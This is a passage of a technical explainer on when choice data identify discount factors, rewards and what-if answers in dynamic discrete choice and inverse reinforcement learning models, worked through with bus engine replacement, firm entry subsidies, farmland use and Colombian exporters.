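For example, suppose the analyst wrongly assumes that the bus owner ignores the future. The analyst still knows that a replacement costs 2, but reads the log-odds of 1.37 and 0.37 directly as differences in this period's reward. Keeping an engine then seems to cost 0.63 if it is new and 1.63 if it is old, instead of 0 and 1. This model also reproduces the owner's choices exactly. But if the cost of a replacement rises by 1, it predicts that the owner will replace 20 per cent of old engines instead of 22 per cent. All four models in the table gave the same answer to this question, but the answer depends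 on the discount factor.

The same problem explains why Rust's evidence that Zurcher planned ahead disappeared when Rust let operating costs take any shape. Economists usually deal with the problem by assuming a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95, or a particular formula for the rewards. Abbring and Daljord object that these assumptions often have no economic justification, and note that estimated discount factors differ greatly between groups of people and kinds of decision.

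### Using choices that differ only in their future

A better approach is to compare two situations that offer the same reward now but lead to different futures. If people behave differently in them, the difference must come from how they value the future. Economists call this assumption of equal current rewards an exclusion restriction.

Adding a middle age to the bus example shows how this works. A kept engine goes from new to middle-aged to old. Keeping a new or middle-aged engine costs 0, keeping an old one costs 1, and replacing any engine costs 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the owner replaces 16.8 per cent of new engines, 26.2 per cent of middle-aged ones and 49.1 per cent of old ones.

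Now suppose an analyst knows these probabilities but not the discount factor. The analyst also knows that new and middle-aged engines cost the same to keep, and that a replacement costs the same at every age. By the softmax rule, keeping a new engine is worth 1.60 more to the owner than replacing it, and keeping a middle-aged one is worth 1.03 more. The gap of 0.57 must come from next period, when the owner will have a middle-aged engine in one case and an old one in the other. The difference in value between those two engines is

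$$V(\text{middle-aged})-V(\text{old})=\log\frac{0.491}{0.262}=0.63$$

Dividing 0.57 by 0.63 gives the discount factor, 0.90.

The estimated discount factor is reliable only if the restriction holds. If middle-aged engines cost a little more to keep than new ones, the analyst would mistake part of the effect of that cost for foresight and overestimate the discount factor. In this example, an extra cost of 0.1 would push the estimate above 1, which is outside the model's permitted range, so the analyst would notice the error. If the true discount factor were much lower, the same error could produce a wrong estimate that looked plausible.

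Abbring and Daljord describe a case from Medicare Part D, the American public insurance programme for prescription drugs. In data that Finkelstein and colleagues studied, patients paid 25 per cent of the price of their drugs while their total spending for the year was between 275 and 2,510 dollars. Beyond that, they paid the full price until the total reached 5,726 dollars. A patient whose total is 1,000 dollars and one whose total is 2,400 dollars pay the same for a prescription today, but the second will soon have to pay the full price. A patient who ignores the future would cut back only after reaching 2,510 dollars, while one who plans ahead would start earlier.

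An exclusion restriction does not always identify a single discount factor. Abbring and Daljord construct an example with three states in which discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 explain the same choices equally well. This can happen because the difference in future value between two situations depends on the discount factor, so the same response can come from someone who cares little about a large difference or a lot about a small one. In general, one restriction leaves only finitely many possible discount factors below any limit less than 1, such as 0.99.

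The engine example has a single answer because replacing an engine erases its history. Replacement also erases history in Rust's model, so his data could in principle reveal Zurcher's discount factor if engines cost the same to operate at two known mileages. Abbring and Daljord themselves doubt this assumption is plausible for the buses.

Magnac and Thesmar had proposed an exclusion restriction that gives a single answer whenever the future differs enough between the two situations. But their restriction applies to a mixture of present and future payoffs, so it is hard to check in practice. Abbring and Daljord found that applied studies often cite it as if it applied to present rewards alone.

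A known final period can also help show how much a person cares about the future. In the last period there is no future to consider, so choices directly reveal the differences in reward between actions. If the rewards were the same one period earlier, any difference in behaviour between the two periods shows how much the person cared about the future. A model of people who give extra weight to the present has two unknown discount factors instead of one, and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that identifying both requires at least two exclusion restrictions.

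An analyst who knows the discount factor still cannot work out the rewards from the observed choices alone. The original and rival bus models both have a discount factor of 0.9 and explain the owner's choices equally well. To choose between them, the analyst needs other evidence, such as the invoices or the owner's choices under different conditions.

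## Which what-if answers survive the ambiguity

When a replacement costs a flat 1 more, the original bus model and its rival give the same answer. Every other reward function that explains the owner's choices with a discount factor of 0.9 also gives that answer, so those choices identify the answer without identifying the rewards.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues worked out a test that shows, for almost any change to the model, whether the answer is identified. For most changes, the test requires only the transition probabilities, the discount factor and an exact statement of the change.

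### How one action's rewards determine the others

For each action $a$, put the rewards in all the states into one column, $r_a$, and the transition probabilities into a table, $P_a$, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. Any reward function that explains the choices then satisfies

$$r_a=\log\pi_a+(I-\beta P_a)V$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a column unchanged when it multiplies it. The same $V$ appears in the equation for every action. The analyst can therefore solve the equation for $V$ using a reference action, written with the subscript 0, and put the result into the equation for any other action:

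$$r_a=M_a r_0+\big(\log\pi_a-M_a\log\pi_0\big),\qquad M_a=(I-\beta P_a)(I-\beta P_0)^{-1}$$

The data reveal everything on the right-hand side except $r_0$.

In the two-state bus example, with replacing as the reference action, the matrix for keeping an engine is

$$M_{\text{keep}}=\begin{pmatrix}1.9&-0.9\\0.9&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first row and column stand for a new engine and the second for an old one. According to the second column, an analyst who raises the assumed reward for replacing an old engine by 1 must also lower the reward for keeping a new engine by 0.9 and raise the reward for keeping an old one by 0.1 to keep matching the data. These changes turn the original model into the rival.

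### The test

Suppose a change turns each action's rewards into $H_a r_a+g_a$. The matrix $H_a$ rescales the rewards or mixes those of different states, and $g_a$ adds known amounts. The change may also alter the transition probabilities, which turns $M_a$ into a new matrix $\tilde M_a$. The equation that linked the old rewards to the old choice probabilities must also link the new ones, so the new choice probabilities $\tilde\pi$ satisfy

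$$\log\tilde\pi_a-\tilde M_a\log\tilde\pi_0=\big(H_aM_a-\tilde M_aH_0\big)\,r_0+\text{known terms}$$

Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that the left-hand side determines the new choice probabilities. The only unknown on the right is $r_0$, so the answer is identified exactly when the matrix that multiplies it is zero:

$$H_aM_a=\tilde M_aH_0\quad\text{for every action } a \text{ other than the reference}$$

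A flat rise in the cost of a replacement changes the rewards for replacing by a known amount and doesn't affect the transition probabilities. Both $H$ matrices are then the identity, and the condition becomes $M_a=M_a$, which always holds. A 50 per cent rise multiplies the rewards for replacing by 1.5 but doesn't change those for keeping. The condition then requires $M_{\text{keep}}=1.5\,M_{\text{keep}}$, which is impossible.

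For one-off choices, $\beta$ is zero and every $M_a$ is the identity, so the condition reduces to $H_a=H_0$. Changing the transition probabilities then does not affect the test. More what-if answers are therefore identified for one-off choices than for choices that affect the future, although a percentage change to one action's reward fails the test in both cases.

### What the data reveal about the future

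A simpler way to interpret the condition is to compare an owner who always keeps the engine with one who always replaces it. Excluding taste shocks, the present value of each rule is the discounted sum of its rewards. Choices reveal only the difference between these two present values.

In the original model, an owner who starts with a new engine and always keeps it pays nothing now and 1 in every later period, for a present value of −9. Always replacing costs 2 in every period, for a present value of −20. Always keeping is therefore worth 11 more, or 10 more if the owner starts with an old engine. The table shows these two differences, before and after a price rise, for the four models that explain the owner's choices.

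| Model | Now (new, old) | Replacing costs 1 more | Replacing costs 50% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11, 10 | 21, 20 | 21, 20 |
| Rival | 11, 10 | 21, 20 | 21, 19.5 |
| Keeping set to zero | 11, 10 | 21, 20 | 16.5, 15 |
| Replacing set to zero | 11, 10 | 21, 20 | 11, 10 |

All four models give the same present differences. Adding 1 to the cost of each replacement lowers the present value of always replacing by 10 in every model, so the differences still match afterwards. The effect of a 50 per cent increase depends on the original cost, which cannot be determined from the data.

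Few owners would follow either rule, but the two differences and the transition probabilities are enough to calculate the owner's policy. If the analyst can work out the new differences from the old ones, the answer is identified.

### Changes to the rewards

Adding known amounts to the rewards always passes the test. Victor Aguirregabiria showed this in 2010 for choices between two actions in problems with a final period. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki's *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* (2013) and Norets and Tang's *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models* (2014) extended the result to problems without a final period. Arcidiacono and Miller's *Identifying dynamic discrete choice models off short panels* (2020) showed that it also holds for temporary changes when the data end long before the people's planning horizon.

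A percentage can be a known addition if the analyst observes the amount it applies to. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) re-examined subsidies for Colombian textile exporters. The effect of a subsidy worth 2 per cent of export revenue is identified because the data include that revenue, but the effect of a 25 per cent subsidy on the cost of starting to export is not, because nobody observes that cost.

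When a what-if question changes unobserved rewards by a percentage, its answer is rarely identified. For it to be identified, the change must multiply the rewards of all actions within a state by the same factor. If that factor is also the same in every state, the answer is identified. If it differs between states, the transition probabilities must also fit a special pattern. If every state has its own factor, all actions must have the same transition probabilities. Today's choice would then have no effect on the future, so there would be no reason to use a dynamic model.

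Giving one group another group's rewards is also risky. Suppose two garages run identical buses on identical routes, but garage A replaces engines earlier than garage B. If A took on all of B's rewards, it would behave like B, so the answer is identified. But the answer is not identified if A took on only B's replacement costs, because we cannot infer the two garages' costs on a common scale from their choices. Applied studies often swap only part of the reward. For example, Ryan (2012) replaced cement firms' entry costs from after the US Clean Air Act Amendments with those from before.

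When two garages have different routes, even a complete swap usually fails, because B's choices show how someone with B's rewards behaves on B's routes, not how they would behave on A's.

### Changes to the actions and the transitions

The answer to a what-if question about removing an action survives the ambiguity if the remaining actions keep their rewards and transition probabilities. The differences in present value between those actions can be estimated from the data. Keane and Merlo (2010), for instance, asked what politicians would do if they could not take private jobs after leaving Congress.

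If removing an action also removes states, the analyst has to decide where the probability of reaching those states should go, and the what-if answer may depend on that decision. The decision isn't needed in the many models where the state consists of the person's last action and outside conditions the person cannot influence. In these models, no remaining action leads to the states that record the removed one, so there is no probability to reassign.

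What-if questions about new actions are harder to answer. Suppose a second supplier offers the bus owner the same engine for 0.5 less than the current supplier. Buying it has the same transition probabilities as buying from the current supplier, and the reward is higher by a known amount, so the owner's past choices identify the response. But suppose a company offers to take over the bus for a fixed fee. Even if the analyst knows the fee, the owner's choices between keeping and replacing the engine don't show how the owner would respond. Raising the rewards for keeping and replacing by the same amount would leave those choices unchanged but make the offer less attractive.

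In general, the new action's reward must be a weighted average of the existing actions' rewards, plus a known amount if necessary. Its transition probabilities must be the same weighted average of the existing actions' probabilities, with the same weights in every state.

Changed transition probabilities usually fail the test too, as Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, and Norets and Tang, showed. If the rewards stay the same, the condition becomes $\tilde M_a=M_a$, and most changes to the transition probabilities alter $M_a$. Suppose that better oil gives a new engine an even chance of still being new after a period of use. The original bus model predicts that the owner would replace 47 per cent of old engines instead of 41 per cent, because a new engine is worth more if it stays new for longer. The rival model predicts a fall to 38 per cent. In that model the owner prefers an old engine, which is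 cheaper to replace, so a new engine that takes longer to become old is less attractive.

Arcidiacono and Miller describe an exception. The answer can be identified if repeating a single action eventually erases the effects of earlier choices and the analyst knows that action's rewards. Replacing a bus engine erases its history in one step, so an analyst with invoices for every replacement could predict the effect of the better oil.

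A change in the discount factor must meet the same condition as a change in the transition probabilities. A change in the distribution of the taste shocks does not affect the test, as long as the analyst can state both the old and the new distribution.

### What a correct formula for the reward adds

Most applied studies do not let the reward take any value in every state. A common formula divides the state into a part $k$ that the decision maker influences, such as whether a firm is already in a market, and a part $w$ that they do not, such as demand. The reward is then

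$$r(a,k,w)=\theta_0(a,k)+\theta_1(a,k)\,Z(a,w)$$

where $Z$ is something the analyst can measure, such as revenue minus variable costs, and $\theta_0$ covers costs that do not vary with $w$. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that choices identify $\theta_1$ if $w$ takes at least three values and changes expected future returns enough. They do not identify $\theta_0$.

Changing the term that contains $Z$ is then like adding a known amount, so it passes the test. Changing $\theta_0$ by a percentage can still fail. The formula helps most with changes in how $w$ moves over time, such as more volatile demand. These fail without a formula but pass with this one, because reward functions that fit the data can now differ only through a function $f(k)$, whose expected value next period does not depend on how $w$ moves.

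This result depends on the formula being right. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki give the example of a hotel chain that buys land when it enters a town, pays property tax while it operates and sells the land when it leaves. The price of land therefore affects its entry cost, its fixed cost and its scrap value. A change in how land prices move over time would alter the part of the reward that choices do not reveal, so the chain's response would not be identified. An analyst who assumed that these costs did not depend on land prices would get a single answer, but only because of that assumption.

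### Why welfare needs more than behaviour

Suppose all the bus owner's costs double, while the taste shocks stay the same. All four models then predict the same new choice probabilities, because the change multiplies every reward by 2. But for an owner with an old engine, value falls by 10.7 in the original model and by 9.7 in the rival. In the model that sets the reward for replacing to zero, value rises by 9.3, because none of the rewards is negative, so doubling them makes the owner better off.

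The values in any two models that fit the data differ by $f(s)$. A change has the same effect on welfare in both models only if their values still differ by $f(s)$ afterwards. Doubling every reward doubles this difference, so its effect on welfare is not the same in both models.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues therefore add a second condition for welfare:

$$H_0=(I-\beta\tilde P_0)(I-\beta P_0)^{-1}$$

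Known additions meet it, and so does any change that passes the first test and leaves one action's rewards and transition probabilities unchanged, since the analyst can choose that action as the reference.

### Two subsidies for a new firm

In the simulated market of Kalouptsidi and colleagues, a firm that sells a quantity $Q$ gets a price of $w-1.5Q$, where $w$ is 20, 17 or 12 depending on demand, and each unit costs 11 to make. At its best price, the firm makes a profit, before other costs, of 13.5 when demand is high, 6 when it is medium and 0.17 when it is low. The firm pays 9 to enter the market and 5.5 for each further period it stays active, and receives 10 when it leaves. The discount factor is 0.95.

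The researchers supposed that an analyst knows the firm's choice probabilities, its profits before other costs and how demand moves, but not the scrap value, the fixed cost or the entry cost. The analyst sets either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero and estimates the other two amounts. The researchers then compared a flat subsidy of 0.9 with a subsidy of 10 per cent of the entry cost. Both cut the true entry cost from 9 to 8.1.

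| | True model | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Chance of entry at low demand, no subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| With the flat subsidy | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| With the percentage subsidy | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Gain in the firm's value, flat subsidy | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
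| Gain in the firm's value, percentage subsidy | 5.5 | −0.3 | 89.8 |

The gains in value are for a firm that is out of the market when demand is low.

The three models differ by one number, $x$. Raising the scrap value by $x$ makes being in the market more attractive, so the analyst must raise the entry cost by $0.95x$ and lower the fixed cost by $0.05x$ to match the same choices. Setting $x$ to −10 gives the model with no scrap value, and setting it to 110 gives the model with no fixed cost.

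With the scrap value set to zero, the percentage subsidy takes 0.05 away from the firm, because the estimated entry cost is negative. With the fixed cost set to zero, the subsidy pays the firm 11.35, more than twelve times the true subsidy. The firm can then pay 102.15 to enter and collect 120 by leaving a period later. With medium demand, the model predicts that an active firm will stay 0.4 per cent of the time, while the true figure is 69.6 per cent.

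The researchers also changed how demand moves, making all three levels equally likely in every period. Under both normalisations, the model correctly predicted that entry at low demand would rise to 87.0 per cent. The formula for the reward makes this possible because the unknown costs in it do not depend on demand.

Finally, they gave the firm the lower entry cost of a second market. True entry at low demand rose to 91.4 per cent. The model without a scrap value predicted 81.7 per cent, and the one without a fixed cost predicted 100 per cent. Both correctly predicted an increase, but the model without a scrap value did so by luck, because its estimated entry costs had the wrong sign in both markets.

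### A fertiliser tax on American farmland

The farmland study by Kalouptsidi and colleagues combines satellite-based records of land use with land sales, soil and terrain data, and government figures on farm production and costs. The data cover 515 US counties from 2010 to 2013, with two earlier years for 132 of them.

Each year, the owner of a field decides whether to plant crops. The state includes the number of years since the field last had crops, counted as zero, one, or two or more. About 85 per cent of fields with crops keep them the next year. Between 27 and 43 per cent of fields return to crops after one year without them, depending on the year, but only 1.6 per cent do so after two.

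The researchers estimated the costs of switching between land uses twice, first using Scott's assumption that not planting has no switching cost and then using land prices instead. If a field sells for what it is worth to its owner, the price measures $V(s)$. The analyst can then calculate each reward directly from the equation that links rewards, choice probabilities and values.

| Average cost of planting crops, dollars per acre | Not planting set to zero | Using land prices |
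|---|---|---|
| After crops | 722 | 1,229 |
| After one year without crops | 2,584 | 1,119 |
| After two or more years without crops | 5,071 | 4,530 |

The estimates based on land prices are more plausible in one respect. Leaving a field fallow for a year lets the soil recover, so it should not more than triple the cost of planting. However, these estimates are imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval of 284 to 4,020 dollars for planting after one year without crops.

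Both methods predict that a lasting 10 per cent rise in crop returns would increase cropland by about 5.7 per cent in the long run, an elasticity of 0.57. The analyst can measure crop returns and identify from owners' choices how strongly they respond to those returns, so this answer passes the test.

The researchers then asked about a fertiliser tax. They could not observe how much fertiliser a fallow year saves, so they assumed that the tax would raise the cost of replanting by 10 per cent of the fallow year's benefit. The size of the tax therefore depends on the difference between two estimated costs, so the question fails the test.

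When the model is estimated using land prices, it predicts that the tax would reduce cropland by 16 per cent. When the cost of not planting is set to zero instead, it predicts an increase of 32 per cent. The predictions differ because the methods give different estimates of the benefit of a fallow year. The land-price method's average estimate is about 110 dollars an acre, so the tax adds about 11 dollars to the cost of replanting. The other method's average estimate is about −1,860 dollars, which turns the tax into a subsidy of about 186 dollars.

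The answer based on land prices assumes that sale prices equal the owners' values. The researchers found that fields that sold looked similar to other fields, and saw no sign that land use changed after a sale. These findings make it less likely that the fields sold were unusual, but do not show that their prices equal the owners' values.

### Rust's demand curve for engines

Whether Zurcher's choices determine Rust's demand curve depends on how the analyst models the price change and what they assume about the cost of a replacement.

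Suppose the cost of a replacement at mileage $x$ is $\varphi(x)$. The reward for replacing is $-\varphi(x)-c(0)$, and the reward for keeping a new engine is $-c(0)$. If replacement costs rise by a proportion $\lambda$, the new reward for replacing is

$$r(x,\text{replace})+\lambda\big[r(x,\text{replace})-r(0,\text{keep})\big]$$

This formula mixes the rewards of two actions, so Kalouptsidi and colleagues apply a more general version of their test. With keeping as the reference action, the answer would be identified only if $M_{\text{replace}}$ had ones in its first column and zeros everywhere else. A matrix of that form has no inverse, but $M_{\text{replace}}$ always has one, so no data can identify the answer.

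It passes if the analyst accepts Rust's assumption that a replacement costs the same at every mileage. The expression in square brackets is then the same number in every state, and the analyst can identify that number from choices, so the percentage increase becomes a known addition.

An analyst can answer a what-if question about a rise of a fixed number of dollars without the assumption, but only if they know how many dollars one unit of reward is worth. Rust's conversion relied on an estimate from a model with a constant replacement cost. To avoid the assumption, an analyst would need another way to convert between dollars and reward, such as observing how choices changed after a known change in price.

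The demand curve also depends on the assumed distribution of the taste shocks. Norets and Tang left this distribution unspecified in Rust's model and found that assuming a particular one can considerably affect the estimated rewards but may have little effect on the predicted choice probabilities in most states.

### Checking a question before answering it

An analyst can apply the test without matrix algebra by building several models that fit the data and comparing their answers.

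1. Write the change as an exact formula. If it only adds known amounts to the rewards, or removes an action and nothing else, the effect on behaviour is identified and the analyst can stop here.
2. List what is known about the rewards from other sources, such as invoices, and any formula that the analyst is willing to defend. Leave out normalisations that serve only to produce a single estimate.
3. Choose a function $f$ and add $f(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)f(s')$ to the fitted rewards. Use only functions that are consistent with the list. Re-solve the model under the old conditions to confirm that it gives the same choice probabilities as before.
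4. Apply the change to the fitted model and to the alternative, re-solve both and compare the choice probabilities. For a question about welfare, compare the changes in $V(s)$ as well.

One disagreement shows that the answer is not identified, but agreement is conclusive only if the analyst tries enough alternatives. One alternative for each number left undetermined is enough when the new rewards are a linear function of the old ones, as in all the examples here, and the list contains only exact equations. With no outside information, this means one alternative for each state, setting $f$ to 1 in that state and 0 in the others. In the firm entry example, one alternative is enough because only $x$ is unknown. Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2026) give an equivalent matrix calculation that takes such outside information into account.

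The procedure treats the discount factor as known, so the analyst should also refit the model with other plausible values and repeat the forecast.

It also covers only one decision maker. If rivals respond to the change, the analyst can use it to check a firm's best response to a fixed rival policy, but not the outcome after everyone has adjusted. Kline and Tamer (2024) develop a method for finding the range of possible outcomes when a game has several equilibria in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*.

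## Narrowing the range of answers with more data, or reporting bounds

If the replacement cost rises by 50 per cent, the four bus models predict that the owner will replace between 22 and 41 per cent of old engines. More records of the same kind would not narrow this range. The analyst can instead observe the owner under different conditions, collect other evidence about the rewards, or report the range.

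### Observing a second environment

The original bus model and its rival gave different predictions for a better oil that gives a new engine a 50 per cent chance of still being new after a period of use. If the garage switches to this oil, the owner's choices will show which model is right. The original model predicts that the owner will replace 17.5 per cent of new engines and 47.5 per cent of old ones, and the rival predicts 21.5 and 38.1 per cent.

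The analyst can learn from the switch without having thought of the rival. Let $d_1$ be how much more, before the switch, a bus with a new engine is worth to the owner than a bus with an old one, and let $d_2$ be the same difference after the switch. Suppose the owner's choices after the switch match the original model's predictions.

Replacing an engine has the same rewards and leads to the same next state before and after the switch. Any change in the difference in value must therefore show up in the probabilities of replacing:

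$$d_2-d_1=\log\frac{0.475}{0.175}-\log\frac{0.409}{0.203}=1.00-0.70=0.30$$

Keeping a new engine gives a second equation. The reward for keeping it, relative to replacing it, is the log-odds of keeping plus the discounted loss from ageing. Before the switch, the engine always ages, so this reward is $1.37+0.9\,d_1$. Afterwards it ages half the time, so the reward is $1.55+0.45\,d_2$. If the rewards have not changed, these two expressions are equal. Together with the first equation, this gives $d_1=0.70$ and $d_2=1.00$.

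The differences between rewards then follow as before. In particular, replacing an engine costs the same whether it is new or old. The analyst can therefore rule out the rival, in which $d_1$ is −0.30, without any invoices.

The analyst still cannot tell whether a constant has been added to every reward. If every cost were 1 higher than in the original model, a 50 per cent rise in the replacement cost would add 1.5 instead of 1, and the owner would replace 16 per cent of old engines instead of 22 per cent. To predict the effect of a percentage rise, the analyst needs one more fact, such as that a new engine costs nothing to run.

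### How different the environments must be

Cao and colleagues showed that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant, and Rolland and colleagues (2022) also found that two can be enough. To see what "sufficiently different" means, number the environments 1 and 2. For every action $a$, the equation that links rewards, choice probabilities and values must give the same reward in both:

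$$\log\pi^{(1)}_a+(I-\beta P^{(1)}_a)V^{(1)}=\log\pi^{(2)}_a+(I-\beta P^{(2)}_a)V^{(2)}$$

With $X$ states, the unknowns are the $2X$ values in $V^{(1)}$ and $V^{(2)}$. Collecting the equations for all $A$ actions gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}I-\beta P^{(1)}_1&-(I-\beta P^{(2)}_1)\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\beta P^{(1)}_A&-(I-\beta P^{(2)}_A)\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}V^{(1)}\\V^{(2)}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\log\pi^{(2)}_1-\log\pi^{(1)}_1\\ \vdots\\ \log\pi^{(2)}_A-\log\pi^{(1)}_A\end{pmatrix}$$

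The rank of the large matrix is the number of independent equations. It can be at most $2X-1$, because adding the same constant to all the values leaves the left-hand side unchanged. If the rank is exactly $2X-1$, the data determine the reward up to a constant.

The condition fails if the same part of the reward is hidden in both environments. For example, better oil does not change the weather, so the cost of a cold month would stay hidden with either oil.

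Cao and colleagues showed that observing the same person with two different discount factors can also work. For example, a firm's discount factor might change with the interest rate on its loans. The equations are the same, except that each environment has its own $\beta$. The analyst has to know both discount factors, although *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) studies how to identify the discount factor too.

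An answer can be imprecise even when the data meet the rank condition. In the bus example, the analyst finds $d_1$ by dividing a difference in log-odds by 0.45, so an error of 0.05 in the log-odds becomes an error of 0.11 in $d_1$. If the oil kept only 1 per cent of new engines new, the analyst would divide by 0.009, and the same error would become 5.6.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) found that a reward learned in one environment gives good predictions in another only if the first environment reveals enough of the parts of the reward that matter in the second. They measure this by the angles between the sets of reward changes that cannot be detected in each environment.

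### Choosing which environments to observe

Sometimes the analyst can choose the environments. For example, a robotics laboratory can easily change the weight of an object, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning as much as possible from few demonstrations.

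The method first takes each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how strongly each environment's best policy depends on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It takes the next demonstration from the environment where this dependence is greatest, updates its estimate, and repeats the calculation.

Villin and colleagues measure success by the value an expert would lose by following the policy computed from the estimated reward. This loss is zero only if the computed policy matches the expert's in every state it reaches, so it also measures how well the policy forecasts the expert's behaviour. They proved that, after the first phase, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. For other environments, part of the loss may remain however many demonstrations the analyst collects,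 because the analyst cannot learn the relevant part of the reward from any of the available environments.

In one experiment, the researchers created sets of ten random environments with 20 states and five actions each. After 100 demonstrations, they tested each method on 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Environments all very different | Some similar, some very different |
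|---|---|---|
| Choosing environments from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Choosing after a first phase of taking turns | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Taking turns throughout | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Estimating the reward in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying the expert's choices in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

When the environments were all very different, observing several of them mattered much more than choosing them carefully, though careful choice helped more when some were nearly redundant. With only one environment, estimating a reward and re-solving the model did worse than copying the expert's old policy, because the data left part of the reward undetermined.

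In a second experiment with 100 mazes, the method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. These mazes were informative because the expert wandered at random in them, which showed that none of the reachable squares was better than any other. Choosing mazes from the start took 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that taking turns reached with 100.

These experiments used simulated experts who followed the softmax rule exactly. Villin and colleagues show that an expert who departs from the rule adds an error proportional to the value the expert loses by departing.

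### When the reward changes too

Combining environments works only if the reward is the same in all of them. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that their two environments share a reward, but allow the transition probabilities, discount factors and entropy weights to differ. They estimate the reward and the new policy together, which makes the forecast less sensitive to errors in the reward estimate. However, they observe the expert in only one environment and rely on a normalisation to choose the reward, so their method cannot correct a wrong normalisation.

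With two environments, the analyst can partly check that the reward has stayed the same. The bus example has four equations, one for each action in each state, but only three unknowns, because one of the four values is an arbitrary constant. Suppose the better oil also cuts the cost of running an old engine from 1 to 0.8. The analyst would then find that the reward for keeping an old engine exceeds the reward for replacing it by 1.0 before the switch and by 1.2 afterwards, so the rewards must have changed.

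Other changes would pass the check. Suppose the owner uses the oil only in new engines, and it adds 0.1 to their running cost. All four equations would still have a solution, but $d_1$ would be 0.48 instead of 0.70. The analyst would wrongly conclude that an old engine costs 0.22 less to replace than a new one.

### Adding other measurements

Each independent fact about the rewards or values can supply one of the numbers that choices leave undetermined, as the invoices did in the two-state example. If the invoices are in dollars, the analyst needs a way to convert them into the model's units. Invoices also leave out costs that the accounts don't record, such as passengers' lost goodwill.

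Sale prices can measure the values of states directly, as they did in the farmland study. A hypothetical choice can also reveal these values, provided that it compares different states. For example, the analyst could ask the owner which of two buses they would take as a gift if the buses differed only in the age of their engines. If the owner's answers follow the softmax rule with the same shock scale, the owner will pick the bus with the new engine 67 per cent of the time in the original model and 43 per cent in the rival.

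Asking the owner to compare two maintenance plans for the same bus would add no information, because the owner's past choices already identify the difference in value between the two plans.

People may not know what they would do in an imaginary situation, and nothing is at stake when they answer. The analyst can also ask about some choices the owner has already faced and compare the answers with the records. If the two agree, the other answers are more credible, though unfamiliar choices may be harder to predict.

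Stated expectations are evidence of the transition probabilities the owner plans with. If the owner thinks the better oil keeps 70 per cent of new engines new, but the true figure is 50 per cent, an analyst who assumes the owner plans with 50 per cent will infer the wrong rewards from the owner's choices. Using the stated expectations removes this source of error, but does not identify the rewards.

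*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) combines different kinds of evidence by keeping only the rewards consistent with all of it. The method also allows for weaker evidence. If the owner says only that they would prefer the bus with the new engine, the analyst can rule out the rival but can't find the exact difference in value. Many rewards may remain, so there may still be a range of answers.

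### Computing the range of answers

An analyst with no new data can still bound the answer with facts about the rewards that are too weak to give a single one. Suppose the analyst in the bus example assumes only that a new engine costs nothing to run, that running an old engine does not earn the owner money, and that no replacement costs more than 3, the supplier's list price. Under these assumptions, if replacement costs rose by 50 per cent, the owner would replace between 16 and 38 per cent of old engines. The owner now replaces 41 per cent, so the analyst can say that replacements would fall, but not by exactly how much.

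The range narrows to between 16 and 22 per cent if we also assume that replacing an old engine costs at least as much as replacing a new one. This should hold if the owner can sell the engine they remove, because an old engine should not sell for more than a new one.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2026) developed a general way to compute such ranges. The computer searches for the reward function that gives the highest answer, and then for the one that gives the lowest. In both searches, the reward function has to

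- explain the observed choices,
- satisfy the analyst's restrictions, such as that costs are not negative or that profits rise with demand, and
- produce the new choice probabilities when the computer re-solves the model after the change.

If the answer is a single number that varies continuously with the rewards, every value between its lowest and highest possible values is also possible, so the computer needs to find only those two. For a model as large as Rust's, each search covers 180 rewards and 90 new choice probabilities, which ordinary optimisation software can handle.

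*Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions* (Li, 2026) similarly treats the what-if question as further restrictions on the model. This approach also covers models that allow several outcomes, such as games with more than one equilibrium.

### Bounds for entry and export subsidies

Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested their method on a simulated firm that decides whether to enter, stay in or leave a market. In the true model, a subsidy covering 20 per cent of the firm's entry cost reduces the share of time the firm is active by 6.4 percentage points, because cheaper re-entry also makes the firm more willing to leave.

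The researchers first assumed that the analyst knows the firm's profits before fixed costs, that staying out earns nothing, and that entry and fixed costs are not negative. Under these assumptions, the time the firm is active falls by between 0 and 12.4 points. They then also assumed that a firm in the market earns more when demand is high, and that entering costs at least one period's profit but no more than the average profit from staying in forever. This raised the smallest possible fall to 3.4 points, so the effect must be negative if the assumptions hold.

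These assumptions also ruled out a scrap value of zero, a common normalisation. An analyst who set the scrap value to zero to get a single answer would have used a value inconsistent with the data and these few mild assumptions.

The researchers then returned to the Colombian exporters, using data on 64 makers of knitted fabric from 1981 to 1991. Das, Roberts and Tybout had found that subsidies to export revenue increased exports the most per peso spent, followed by subsidies to fixed costs and then to entry costs. The table shows how much of this ranking holds under weaker assumptions.

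| Extra export revenue per peso of subsidy | Costs not negative | Limits on profits and entry costs added | Constant scrap value added | 90% confidence interval, all assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
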